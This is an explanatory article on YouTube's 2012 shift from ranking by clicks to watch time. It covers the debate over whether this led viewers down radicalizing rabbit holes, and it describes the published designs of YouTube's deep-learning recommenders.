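# YouTube's move to watch time and the debate over recommendation rabbit holes

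## How YouTube recommends videos, and what the rabbit-hole thesis claims

YouTube is Google's video-sharing service. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in Alex Kantrowitz's September 2026 interview, *Why We're Betting On AI And Not Afraid Of It*, that more than two billion people use it every day. It holds far more video than anyone could look through, so what people watch depends a good deal on the recommender, the software that picks and orders videos for each viewer. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to favour those that kept people watching. Critics have since argued that this change drew viewers towards conspiracy theories and political extremism. Researchers have tested this argument in several ways, with conflicting results.

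### Where recommendations appear and what feeds them

When signed-in viewers open YouTube, the home page shows them a mix of personalized recommendations, subscriptions and news. While a video plays, a panel called "Up Next" offers others, and if autoplay is on, the next one starts by itself. Shorts, which are brief vertical clips, have their own player, where viewers swipe from one clip to another instead of choosing from a list. Viewers decide what to search for, but YouTube orders the results, and in 2012 it announced that it had started adjusting that order to reward videos that keep people watching.

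On the home page, YouTube relies mainly on a person's watch history, while the main signal for Up Next is the video now playing. A month of flat-earth videos should therefore change someone's home page much more than the Up Next panel beside a cooking lesson. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a result of this kind. The experimenters filled a viewing history with an unwanted topic and then tried to clear it out, and neither step had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Two careful studies can therefore disagree because one collected home pages and the other collected Up Next panels.

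YouTube's recommender uses records of what viewers do, comparing each person's habits with those of people who watch similar things. In a 2021 account of the system, Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's engineering vice-president, gives the example of a tennis fan who is shown jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos also like jazz. An impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one viewer, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that people click. After the click, YouTube measures how long people watch, in minutes and as a percentage of the video, and then considers likes and survey answers.

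Each signal has a known weakness. A click shows only that the title and thumbnail looked good. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who wants Wimbledon highlights but keeps ending up with videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Watch time, the total time that viewers spend watching, helps detect this because viewers usually leave a video they didn't want. But people also watch videos they later regret, as Goodrow says he has done late at night. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few viewers fill in the survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos, and checks it against real answers that it kept out of the training.

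Goodrow points out that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so even perfect predictions of viewers' star ratings would not be enough. For news and information, YouTube therefore gives judgments about quality priority over the usual signals.

An objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune a recommender to maximize. A proxy is something measurable that they use in place of what they actually want to maximize. YouTube tells video makers that its system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. Nobody can measure long-term satisfaction directly, so clicks, minutes watched and predicted star ratings serve as proxies. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each one counts, and there may be no single answer. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*,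 YouTube's Todd Beaupré explains that the weights differ between people and devices, so time spent may matter more on a television and a "like" more on a phone.

### Why longer viewing pays

Advertising is YouTube's largest source of income. YouTube took in more than $60 billion from advertising and subscriptions in 2025, according to the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Tubefilter (2026) put the advertising revenue at about $40.4 billion. Many advertisements run in breaks within a video, and EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* explains that a viewer who leaves early triggers fewer of those breaks. Someone who watches three videos instead of one also passes three openings for an advertisement. Alphabet's executives compare formats by "revenue per watch hour" and told investors that Shorts earn more by this measure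 than ordinary videos in several countries, including the United States.

Creators have the same incentive, since YouTube shares its revenue with them. In the 2012 post that explained the new ranking, YouTube promised them that more time watching would mean more revenue. According to *YouTube mění výpočet zhlédnutí, čísla porostou rychleji*, a Czech report by Lupa.cz, YouTube still pays creators for hours of active watching and, on Shorts, for active views, although since 24 August 2026 it has counted a public "view" from the first frame of playback.

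But the link between watch time and revenue is looser than critics sometimes assume. People who pay for the ad-free version bring in no more money when they watch for another hour. Goodrow also argues that YouTube loses revenue on what it calls borderline content, videos that come close to breaking its rules, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside it. In February 2026, he testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media companies deliberately made their platforms addictive to children. The lawyer questioning him had company documents indicating that engagement was a priority, as Channels Television reported in *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026).

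### The 70% figure

Almost every account of the recommender's power goes back to a remark by Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. In January 2018 he told an audience at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, that recommendations drove about 70% of the time people spent watching YouTube. Tubefilter, in *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018), contrasted this with viewing that began with a search. Viewers were then watching about a billion hours a day, so recommendations would have accounted for about 700 million of them.

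The widely cited 70% figure is uncertain. One news report of the talk gives "more than 75 percent" in the CBS News copy, *CES: YouTube's AI is the puppetmaster over what you watch* (2018), but "more than 70 percent" in the VideoNuze copy, *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch*. Reports also differ on what Mohan was counting. He spoke of 70% of "viewed content" in Cheddar's *YouTube's Artificial Intelligence Keeps You Glued to the Screen*, but of 70% of views in the same outlet's *YouTube Ventures Into the Golden Age of TV*. A share of views is different from a share of hours watched, because a ten-second view counts as much as a two-hour one.

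None of these reports defines "driven by." The home page mixes new suggestions with videos from channels that a person already follows, and Mohan did not say whether he counted clicks on the followed channels' videos. He also did not say how he treated videos that autoplay started, or which countries and months the figure covered. A larger gap is that the figure describes how people reached a video, not what they would have watched without recommendations. Some would have searched for the same video.

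No newer official percentage seems to have replaced it. In 2021 Goodrow wrote only that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search. Scholars still use the old number. For example, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) cites it as 70% of videos watched. Mohan's emphasis has changed. In 2018 he credited long mobile sessions, more than an hour on average, to "what our recommendations engines are putting in front of you". In 2026 he told Kantrowitz that "it's not about the AI picking the content" and that viewers do the picking.

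### Tufekci's column

The rabbit-hole thesis is the view that YouTube's recommender, by maximizing watch time, leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos and so radicalizes some of them. Its best-known statement is a March 2018 New York Times column by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, an article listed by the Social Science Research Council, credits her with stating it first.

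In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) describes watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 presidential campaign to check some quotations. YouTube then began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she opened a second account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, YouTube soon recommended left-wing conspiracy videos, including some that blamed the United States government for the September 11 attacks. She found a similar pattern outside politics, where videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons.

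She attributed this to Google's business model, not to a plot by engineers. Google sells people's attention to advertisers, so it earns more the longer they stay, and the algorithm, she wrote, "seems to have concluded" that people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sweeter and fattier food as its customers' tastes adjust, and whose managers tell the health department that they are only giving people what they want. Much of her argument depends on this comparison, because a company that shapes its customers' tastes cannot justify what it serves by pointing to demand.

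Tufekci called her own conclusion a suspicion, and said that good data was hard to get because Google was reluctant to share any with independent researchers. She offered only "the first inklings of confirmation", chiefly the work of Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer. David Z. Morris, in Fortune's *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (2018), agreed that the exercise was unscientific, but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Tufekci does not report how many videos she watched, how she chose among the recommendations, or how she decided that one video was more extreme than another, a flaw that later researchers had to deal with. The move from jogging to ultramarathons may show only that people who watch a lot about a hobby also like its harder forms.

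### Five claims in one thesis

People often accept or reject the thesis whole, but it joins five claims that evidence can support or undermine separately:

1. YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who did not seek them.
2. Following the recommendations leads to steadily more extreme videos.
3. People watch more extreme material than they would by their own choice.
4. This viewing changes their beliefs.
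5. Optimizing for watch time is the cause.

Suppose Daniel uses YouTube for campaign speeches and for advice on putting up shelves. If YouTube recommends a Holocaust-denial video beside one of the speeches, though he has never looked for one, the first claim is true of him. If he then clicks on it out of curiosity and the next recommendations are football highlights and the evening news, the second claim is false of him, because his recommendations have not become steadily more extreme.

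Now suppose that each video at the top of the panel is a little more extreme than the one before, so that anyone who clicked the first suggestion twenty times in a row would end up at white nationalist videos. Daniel clicks twice, dislikes what he sees and goes back to his shelves. The path exists, but he has not followed it, so the third claim fails. It would also fail if Daniel had been a committed white nationalist from the start, who would have found the same channels by searching and watched them for just as many hours.

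Or the recommendations lead him to spend thirty hours on videos he would never have looked for. He may still watch them for the spectacle, as some people watch professional wrestling, without changing his politics. The third claim would then be true because he watched more, and the fourth false because his beliefs stayed the same.

Finally, even if Daniel's opinions do change, watch time may not be to blame. The recommender matches him with people whose habits resemble his. If many people who watch the same speeches also watch an extreme channel, a recommender tuned for clicks or five-star ratings might have been just as likely to offer him that channel. Blaming watch time requires showing that a different objective would have led him to different videos. If the fifth claim is false, Daniel would still be shown the extreme channel after YouTube replaced watch time with a better measure, and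 YouTube would have to act on the videos themselves.

The claims also do not strictly build on one another. Daniel could watch a great deal of extreme material without any gradual escalation if he subscribed to a channel after one stray recommendation and kept watching its videos.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Much of the research consists of audits, which test a recommender from outside by recording what it recommends under controlled conditions. Many audits use simulated accounts, also called sock puppets, which are automated browsers or accounts that watch chosen videos so that researchers can record what YouTube then recommends. Cold start is when the recommender has no viewing history for a viewer. An extreme channel is one that a given study classes as extremist. Each study draws its own line, so two findings about "extreme channels" may concern quite different sets of videos.

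Chouaki and colleagues ran such a test to find out whether Google's tracking of people on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations. They had 100 simulated accounts read news articles, 20 at a time, and collected the home-page recommendations before and after. Because of the cold-start problem, YouTube showed no home-page recommendations until an account had watched something, so each account began with a sports video. In a browser that allowed tracking, the videos recommended after the reading resembled known false claims more than those recommended before, by 0.0134 on a measure of textual similarity whose maximum is 1. The researchers found no such increase in a browser that blocked tracking. They call these results preliminary, and the effect is tiny.

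An audit can provide evidence for or against the first claim, and also the second if its accounts keep following YouTube's recommendations. It provides little evidence about the third, because a simulated account has no preferences to compare with its viewing. To test that claim, researchers need records of what real people watched and an estimate of what they would have watched otherwise. The most direct way to get that estimate is an experiment that changes the recommendations for some viewers but not others.

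To find out whether viewers' beliefs change, researchers have to measure the viewers themselves at least twice. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months between. Among other things, the surveys asked whether participants would support a group that broke the law for their cause. Participants whose answers had moved furthest towards such support watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than those whose answers had stayed the same. But only 52 people in the first group had watched enough YouTube to analyse. Their exposure to angry language also fell over the year, whereas it would have risen in a steady descent down a rabbit hole. The study's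 design also can't show whether the videos changed people's views or people whose views were already changing chose videos to match.

The fifth claim is the hardest to test from outside, because only YouTube can compare two objectives on the same viewers on its own site. Outsiders have to rely on company documents, simulations and former employees' accounts. YouTube has released one relevant result. Goodrow reports that when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. If extreme political videos behave the same way, a recommender that maximized watch time well would show fewer of them, which would count against Tufekci's mechanism. However, YouTube gave no data with the figure, and the result may not apply to extreme videos. Total watch time could also rise slightly even if such videos kept a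 minority of viewers, the ones the thesis is about, watching for hours.

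## The 2012 change from views to watch time

### Ranking for clicks

In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system that chose recommendations to maximize video views. Views rose sharply, which delighted the company because it then judged itself by views. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations that year, told Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld that his team noticed the problem only when it looked at whole viewing sessions. Some of the sessions with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewer.

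Goodrow gave the example of a person searching for a boxing match. The top result has a compelling thumbnail but turns out to be someone talking about the fight, so the viewer gives up within a minute and tries another video. In his example, it took four such clicks to reach the footage. A system that maximizes views counts each of those clicks as a success, and it would have scored the session lower if YouTube had offered the footage first. Maximizing views therefore made it harder for people to find what they were looking for. Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster, which speeds up a product in whatever direction its engineers have pointed it.

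Some uploaders exploited this, most famously the "Reply Girls", who drew clicks from other people's videos with thumbnails of their cleavage. When Bob Garfield asked about them in a WNYC Studios radio interview, Goodrow said the new ranking was more than an anti-spam measure and that his team had been working on it since the year before.

The investor John Doerr describes the change in *Measure What Matters* (2018), his book on how companies set goals. The essay *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* summarizes his chapter. In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose watch time as the company's main measure, and he needed six months to persuade them. On 23 January 2012, YouTube's official blog was still celebrating four billion views a day.

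### From March to October 2012

The suggested videos on the home page and beside the player changed first. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube told creators that it had been choosing these by clicks, which it likened to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. Time watched would be the leading indicator, though clicks would still count. In the copy on its British creator blog, dated 12 March, YouTube promised the change for "next week", but Goodrow dates the switch to 15 March, three days later. The British blog had probably reposted a slightly older announcement.

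YouTube explained its reasons in a longer post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, published in August. Adweek's October report, *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*, gives that month and names the writer as Eric Meyerson, who ran YouTube's marketing to creators. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* also dates the post to August. Some accounts give September because YouTube published a copy on its British blog on 6 September.

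In this post YouTube also stated its target more exactly than in March. It wanted to lengthen the whole viewing session, so it would favour videos that increased a person's time on YouTube "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". A video can therefore rank well because of what people watch after it. Suppose a viewer watches one video for ten minutes and then closes the site, but watches another for three minutes and goes on to watch other videos for forty. On this measure, the first video is worth 10 minutes and the second is worth 43.

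YouTube changed its search ranking last. Until then, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012), hits and likes had largely decided a video's place in the results. YouTube added reports on time watched to its statistics for creators on 11 October and announced the new search ranking the next day. By then YouTube was also using watch time in decisions other than ranking. In September it had begun letting more creators design their own thumbnails, after months of testing how this affected watch time.

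### What happened to views and viewing time

Views fell by almost 20% in a single day, according to the company's own figure, which Goodrow gave to Tandon and again in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). He recalled swinging between pride and panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting and that watch time was growing. He told Tandon that the increase in watch time was the second largest YouTube had ever had, after the one that followed its move to Google's search technology, but he gave no number for it.

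Business Insider also reported that average watch time had grown from one minute to four by May 2012, which is almost certainly a misreading. The trade magazine Ad Age had reported in May that the average had grown by one minute, to four, according to MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012). Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) gives averages of 2.96 minutes per video in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 at the latest count. The average therefore rose by a third, and more than two-fifths of the rise came before the March 2012 switch.

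An outside estimate supports the figure of about four minutes. Comscore (2012) estimated that 157.7 million people in the United States watched an average of 7.2 hours of video each on Google's sites in April 2012, across a total of 17 billion views. That works out to about four minutes a view.

It is harder to say how much of the change in viewing the new ranking caused. MediaPost reported that views had fallen 28% since December, and Softpedia noted that the decline began in January, two months before Goodrow's team made the switch. Reports also disagree about total viewing time. Ad Age reported that the minutes people spent on YouTube rose 57% in a year, to 61 billion in March 2012, while Softpedia wrote that total time had fallen along with views. The 61 billion probably covers only the United States, since YouTube claimed over four billion hours a month worldwide, or about 240 billion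 minutes.

VideoNuze used Comscore's monthly data to check whether people were watching for longer. The average viewer spent 378 minutes on YouTube in September 2011 and 419 a year later, up 11%. Over the same year, viewing time per person across all the video sites Comscore tracked rose by 20%. YouTube's monthly figure also rose from 418 minutes in February to 525 in July, then fell back to 419 by September. Swings that large could easily hide a lasting effect of the new ranking or be mistaken for one.

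All these figures count views and minutes. Neither YouTube nor the trade press reported which subjects gained or lost viewers because of the new ranking, so the 2012 data can't show whether the change helped extreme videos.

### How creators responded

Creators whose views collapsed called YouTube to say that something was broken. Goodrow told Business Insider about one who had left his job to make videos and now feared he could not pay his mortgage. Goodrow thought the man's videos had been misleading. Goodrow told Tandon that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear after the change.

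But some creators were already losing viewers before YouTube switched to watch time. The YouTube creator who writes the blog Will Video for Food reported that in October 2011 he was averaging 64% fewer views than three months earlier. In a forum post quoted on the blog, a YouTube employee traced losses like his to an August 2011 change in suggested videos, the most significant in some time.

The new search ranking had mixed effects on his videos. His kitten video rose to first place for "Cute Kitten", which he attributed to its hypnotic music. A slower comic video, once the top result for its subject, had dropped, and he guessed that casual viewers lost patience with its long build-up. He thought the formula suited daily video diarists, whose fans would watch for 10 or 15 minutes as if it were a reality show.

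Marketers and creators tried to work out the new rule and use it. The marketing firm Bounteous explained in *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* that YouTube now counted the total seconds watched rather than the percentage of the video watched. It advised channels to move their branding and credits to the front, because viewers leave when credits start at the end. YouTube heard from some creators who were shortening their videos to raise the percentage watched and others who were lengthening them to collect more minutes. It told both groups that they were wasting their effort, because a short video doesn't necessarily prolong a session and a padded one drives people away.

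The advice to stop thinking about length did not last. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* describes channels that later lengthened their videos to gain watch time and fit in more ad breaks. One creator found that his longer videos held viewers' attention better because he had room for more jokes. Some of the extra length may therefore have been worthwhile, but total watch time doesn't distinguish it from padding.

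### Does more watching mean happier viewers?

YouTube's case for the new measure rested on an inference it shared with creators in August 2012: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Goodrow justified this inference to Tandon by arguing that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, they must be getting more from it.

The argument gives a strong reason to prefer watch time to clicks. A click takes a viewer only a second, while staying for ten minutes uses time he could have spent on something else, and he can see what he is getting when he decides to stay. In the boxing case, watch time immediately identifies the right video.

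Watch time works for videos such as songs and comedy sketches because people want the watching itself. Often, though, they watch as a means to something else. Suppose someone with a dripping tap finds one video that shows the repair clearly in two minutes and another that takes twelve, with digressions. If she watches both to the end, the longer one gets six times the watch time for the same repair. The session target makes this worse, because when the short video succeeds, she closes YouTube to fix the tap and her session ends.

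Happy viewers may well watch more, but people who watch more aren't necessarily happier, since they also stay out of habit or because the next video starts automatically. Total watch time doesn't distinguish these cases. Ten extra hours from one man who can't stop count the same as ten extra minutes each from sixty people who enjoyed themselves.

Even a perfect measure of enjoyment would leave out harm to viewers and other people, as in Goodrow's example of the satisfied flat-earth viewer. This omission is the one that matters most for the rabbit-hole thesis.

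YouTube also had a commercial reason to find the inference convincing. Longer viewing brought in more advertising, and Softpedia pointed out that serving billions of short, unprofitable videos cost the company money. That doesn't make the reasoning insincere, but YouTube could not have told from its revenue whether the change pleased viewers or merely kept them watching, since either would have raised it.

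### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012 YouTube set a companywide target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Accounts differ on who set it. In *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, Efrati names Salar Kamangar, then the chief executive, and "his lieutenants". Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, which retells Doerr's chapter, credits Shishir Mehrotra, a senior YouTube executive. Both accounts could be right if Mehrotra was one of the lieutenants, and the essay on Doerr's book says Mehrotra announced the goal at the company's annual leadership summit. YouTube then gave individual teams, including search, gaming and viewing on television sets, their own shares of the target.

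Efrati reports that a billion hours would have equalled about 20% of the time people spent watching television. In an interview with ICE, the exchange operator, Doerr stressed that the goal was about hours, not revenues or advertisements. But Mark Bergen of Bloomberg, as summarized by TechNewsWorld, reported that YouTube had concluded in 2012 that more watching would let it run more advertisements, and that it rewrote its recommender with the billion hours in mind.

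Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, told Doerr that some people inside the company thought the target "would break the internet", which sounds like a worry about capacity. She thought such a clear and measurable objective would energize people, and she backed it. Bloomberg reported that employees later objected for a different reason, warning executives about extreme and misleading videos.

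YouTube was about a third of the way to its watch-time goal when Wojcicki arrived, and it reached the goal in October 2016. According to Shortform, the team made about 150 small changes in the final year, each of which raised watch time by roughly 0.2%, for a compounded gain of about 35%. The team sometimes accepted a loss of watch time for the sake of better videos, but it always calculated the size of the loss first. This is a powerful way to improve a product if watch time tracks what viewers value. If it does so only most of the time, the same process also selects changes that add minutes without adding value, and this can happen many times a year without anyone intending it.

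*OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* uses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to make this criticism. The essay also blames the watch-time goal for drawing young men into the far right. Its evidence is a handful of individual stories, which can't show what the same people would have watched if YouTube had pursued a different metric.

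YouTube announced on 27 February 2017 that people were watching a billion hours of its videos a day. Goodrow (2017), in *You know what’s cool?*, calculated that one person would need more than 100,000 years to watch that much, and called the total a measure of people's enjoyment. Silicon Republic's *YouTube confirms users watch 1bn hours of video a day* (2017) described it as ten times the viewing of 2012. YouTube's own count from August 2012 comes to about 130 million hours a day, which makes the increase closer to eightfold.

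Within about two years, YouTube was looking for a better measure than hours watched. Fortune (2019) reported that it had introduced two new internal measures. One combined watch time with time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more for people than keep them on their phones, but YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate it.

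## How the deep-learning recommenders choose videos

Most of what outsiders know about how YouTube's recommender works comes from papers that Google's engineers have presented at conferences since 2016. The papers describe deep-learning systems, which make predictions by passing data through many layers of simple calculations and adjust those calculations as they learn from examples. The engineers also explain what they trained each system to maximize, which bears on the fifth claim of the rabbit-hole thesis, the one that blames watch time.

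### From millions of videos to hundreds

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system with two stages, because YouTube couldn't score every video in detail while a page loads. In the first stage, candidate generation, a fast network picks a few hundred videos out of millions. In the second, ranking, a slower network scores each of those in detail, and YouTube shows the viewer the highest-scoring ones. A video the first network misses can't appear, however well it would have scored in the second stage.

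The candidate network predicts which video a person will watch next. It condenses the person's recent viewing and searches into a list of numbers. Each video also has a list, and training adjusts both so that people's lists are close to those of the videos they watch next. To make recommendations, YouTube looks up the videos whose lists are closest to the viewer's.

The engineers used completed views, rather than likes or survey answers, as the measure of success in training because they had far more of them, especially for obscure videos that few people rate. They also took the same number of training examples from each person so that a small group of very active viewers wouldn't shape everyone else's recommendations.

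Another of the engineers' choices bears on the second claim, that recommendations become steadily more extreme. They got much better results by training the network to predict the next video a person watched than by training it to predict a video hidden at random from the middle of the person's history, because people tend to watch videos in a certain order. They watch a series from start to finish, and they often begin with the best-known artists in a genre before moving on to smaller ones. A network trained to predict the next video will tend to lead a new jazz fan from famous artists to obscure ones. If many people who watch campaign speeches later move on to fringe commentators, it will learn that path too, even if nobody designed it to recommend more extreme videos. Tufekci's sequence from jogging to ultramarathons could have come about this way. The engineers didn't examine whether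 viewers of political videos do move in that direction.

The ranking network uses much more detail, including how many videos the viewer has watched from the same channel, how long ago she last watched something on the same topic, and whether YouTube has already shown her this video without getting a click. From this it estimates how many seconds, on average, she will watch the video each time YouTube shows her the thumbnail. The engineers preferred this to the click-through rate for the same reason YouTube adopted watch time in 2012.

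### How the ranking network estimates watch time

Covington and his colleagues got this estimate by altering logistic regression, a standard method for predicting whether something will happen. Its usual form would give the odds of a click. If YouTube shows a video N times and k of those impressions lead to a click, the odds are k / (N − k), or clicked impressions divided by unclicked ones.

The engineers changed how much each impression counts in training. An unclicked impression still counts once, but a clicked one counts as many times as the number of seconds the viewer watched, so a click followed by 30 seconds of viewing counts 30 times. The top of the fraction is then the sum of all the watch times, from T₁ for the first click to Tₖ for the last:

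odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The learned odds equal total watch time divided by N − k, where N is the number of impressions and k is the number of clicks. The engineers wanted the average watch time per impression, which is the same total divided by N. If P is the click-through rate, k / N, the odds equal that average divided by (1 − P). When people click on 2% of impressions, the odds overstate the average by about 2%. Logistic regression learns the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube raises *e* to the power of the network's output to get the score. The network estimates the odds from data about the viewer and the video rather than keeping a separate tally for each video, but the same algebra applies.

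Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Seconds watched per click | 30 | 600 |
| Total seconds watched | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Unclicked impressions | 900 | 960 |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Odds weighted by watch time | 3.33 | 25.0 |
| True average seconds per impression | 3.0 | 24.0 |

A recommender that maximized clicks would rank A first. With the weighting, B's score is 7.5 times A's, though fewer than half as many people click on B.

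The error is larger when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a technical blog post, tests the method on invented data. When about one impression in 1,000 led to a click, the estimate matched the true average to within about 0.1%. When half did, the true average was 6.3 seconds and the estimate was 12.6. The error can also change the order of two videos. If 200 of one video's 1,000 impressions lead to 50 seconds of viewing each, its true average is 10 seconds and its score is 12.5. If 50 of another video's 1,000 impressions lead to 220 seconds each, its true average is higher, at 11 seconds, but its score is only 11.6. The method therefore still slightly favors videos that attract clicks.

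A video's subject doesn't affect the calculation. B's odds are 25 whether it is a concert or a ten-minute rant about a stolen election.

Covington and his colleagues tested the ranking network on pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not. If the network scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the time the person had spent watching the clicked one as mispredicted. Random guessing would mispredict about 50% of watch time. A network with no hidden layers, the intermediate layers that make a network "deep", mispredicted 41.6%, and their best network, with three hidden layers, mispredicted 34.6%. When they trained a network with every impression counting equally, mispredicted watch time rose by 4.1%. This suggests that the weighting helps predict watch time, but because the test was also based on watch time, it can't show whether viewers preferred the results.

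YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that the company kept adjusting its final ranking formula through live tests, but that the formula was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression. This supports the part of the fifth claim that says YouTube ranked mainly by watch time, at least in the system they described. Such a system would favour extreme videos only if people watched them for longer per impression than the alternatives, and the engineers published nothing on whether people did.

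### Rewarding the whole evening

The 2016 network scored a video by the time people were expected to spend on that video alone, although YouTube had said in 2012 that it wanted to lengthen whole sessions. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) came closer to that aim in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that increase its total numerical reward over time. Their system was one of YouTube's many candidate generators, so a separate ranking model still decided which of its suggestions viewers saw.

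A video that YouTube recommends but the viewer doesn't click earns no reward. A click earns a reward that depends on what the viewer does, though Chen and colleagues don't give the formula. The system adds up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours and credits them to the recommendation, with later rewards counting for less. If Maya clicks on a five-minute chess puzzle at eight o'clock and watches chess until ten, the recommendation of the puzzle gets some credit for everything she watches in those two hours.

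For each viewer, the system assigns every video a probability of being recommended, and it updates its picture of the viewer after each watch. It learns these probabilities with REINFORCE, an established algorithm that raises a video's probability in proportion to the reward that followed when YouTube recommended it.

This works well when a system learns from its own recommendations. YouTube's system had to learn mostly from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, and a video they had shown often would collect a lot of reward just because many people saw it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points each. In the records, the old recommender had shown the worst video most often and the best one least often. Without a correction, the new system learned to show each video in proportion to its points multiplied by how often the old recommender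 had shown it. It would show the best video about 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst, and the two middle-ranked videos most often.

Their correction weights each example by the probability that the new system would recommend the video, divided by the probability that the old recommenders did. If the old recommenders showed a video five times as often as the new one would, each record of it gets a weight of one fifth. With this correction, the system in the simulation always chose the best video. YouTube hadn't recorded the old probabilities, so the researchers trained another part of the network to estimate them. They also capped the weights at about 20, because otherwise a rarely shown video that happened to do well could have an enormous influence. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

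The standard correction trains the system to pick the single best video, but YouTube shows a page of them, so Chen and colleagues added a "top-K" correction, where K is the number of videos the system picks. It multiplies each adjustment by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, where π is the video's current probability. With K set to 16, as on YouTube, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a 1% probability, about 0.6 at 20%, and almost zero at 50%. The system raises a promising video's probability quickly and stops once the video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, which leaves room for others.

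In a second simulation, one video was worth 10 points, another 9 and the other eight 1 each, and the system had to recommend two. The standard correction put almost all the probability on the 10-point video. The top-K version split it between the best two, at roughly 0.6 and 0.4 according to figures in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimated from the original chart.

The engineers tested each change on live YouTube traffic. The correction for old records nearly tripled the share of candidates that came from outside the previous system's favourites. It made no significant difference to viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more, although YouTube's experience with view counts had persuaded it to stop judging itself by them. The top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85%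 and slightly reduced the number of videos watched, by 0.16%. The gains can't be added together, because the engineers tested each change against a system that already included the earlier ones.

The software is unlikely to plan a viewer's radicalization in stages, because it adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours and isn't rewarded for changing someone's tastes over a year. But it can learn which videos tend to start a long evening of watching, and after enough of those evenings a person's tastes may change anyway.

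The correction for old records also has an uncertain effect on extreme videos. It gives rarely recommended videos a fairer chance, which helps little-known musicians but might equally help little-known conspiracy theorists. Chen and colleagues rejected purely random exploration of unfamiliar videos because it could lead to inappropriate recommendations. They sampled instead from videos that the system already rated highly.

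### Adding satisfaction to the ranking

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube's engineers ranked the videos offered beside the one now playing. Their system predicted several kinds of behaviour at once, because no single behaviour shows what a video was worth to someone. They divided its objectives into engagement, which covers clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, which covers likes, dismissals and ratings.

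For each candidate, the network predicts all these behaviours, and a formula multiplies the predictions together, giving each a weight. The engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the system did well on both engagement and satisfaction. The weights can change which video ranks first, even when the formula includes satisfaction. The engineers didn't publish the weights or the exact formula, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose YouTube expects a viewer to watch one video for 10 minutes and rate it two stars, and to watch another for 6 minutes and rate it 4.5. If the formula simply multiplies minutes by stars, the second video scores higher, by 27 to 20. If it first raises the stars to the power of 0.25, so that they matter much less, the first scores higher, by 11.9 to 8.7.

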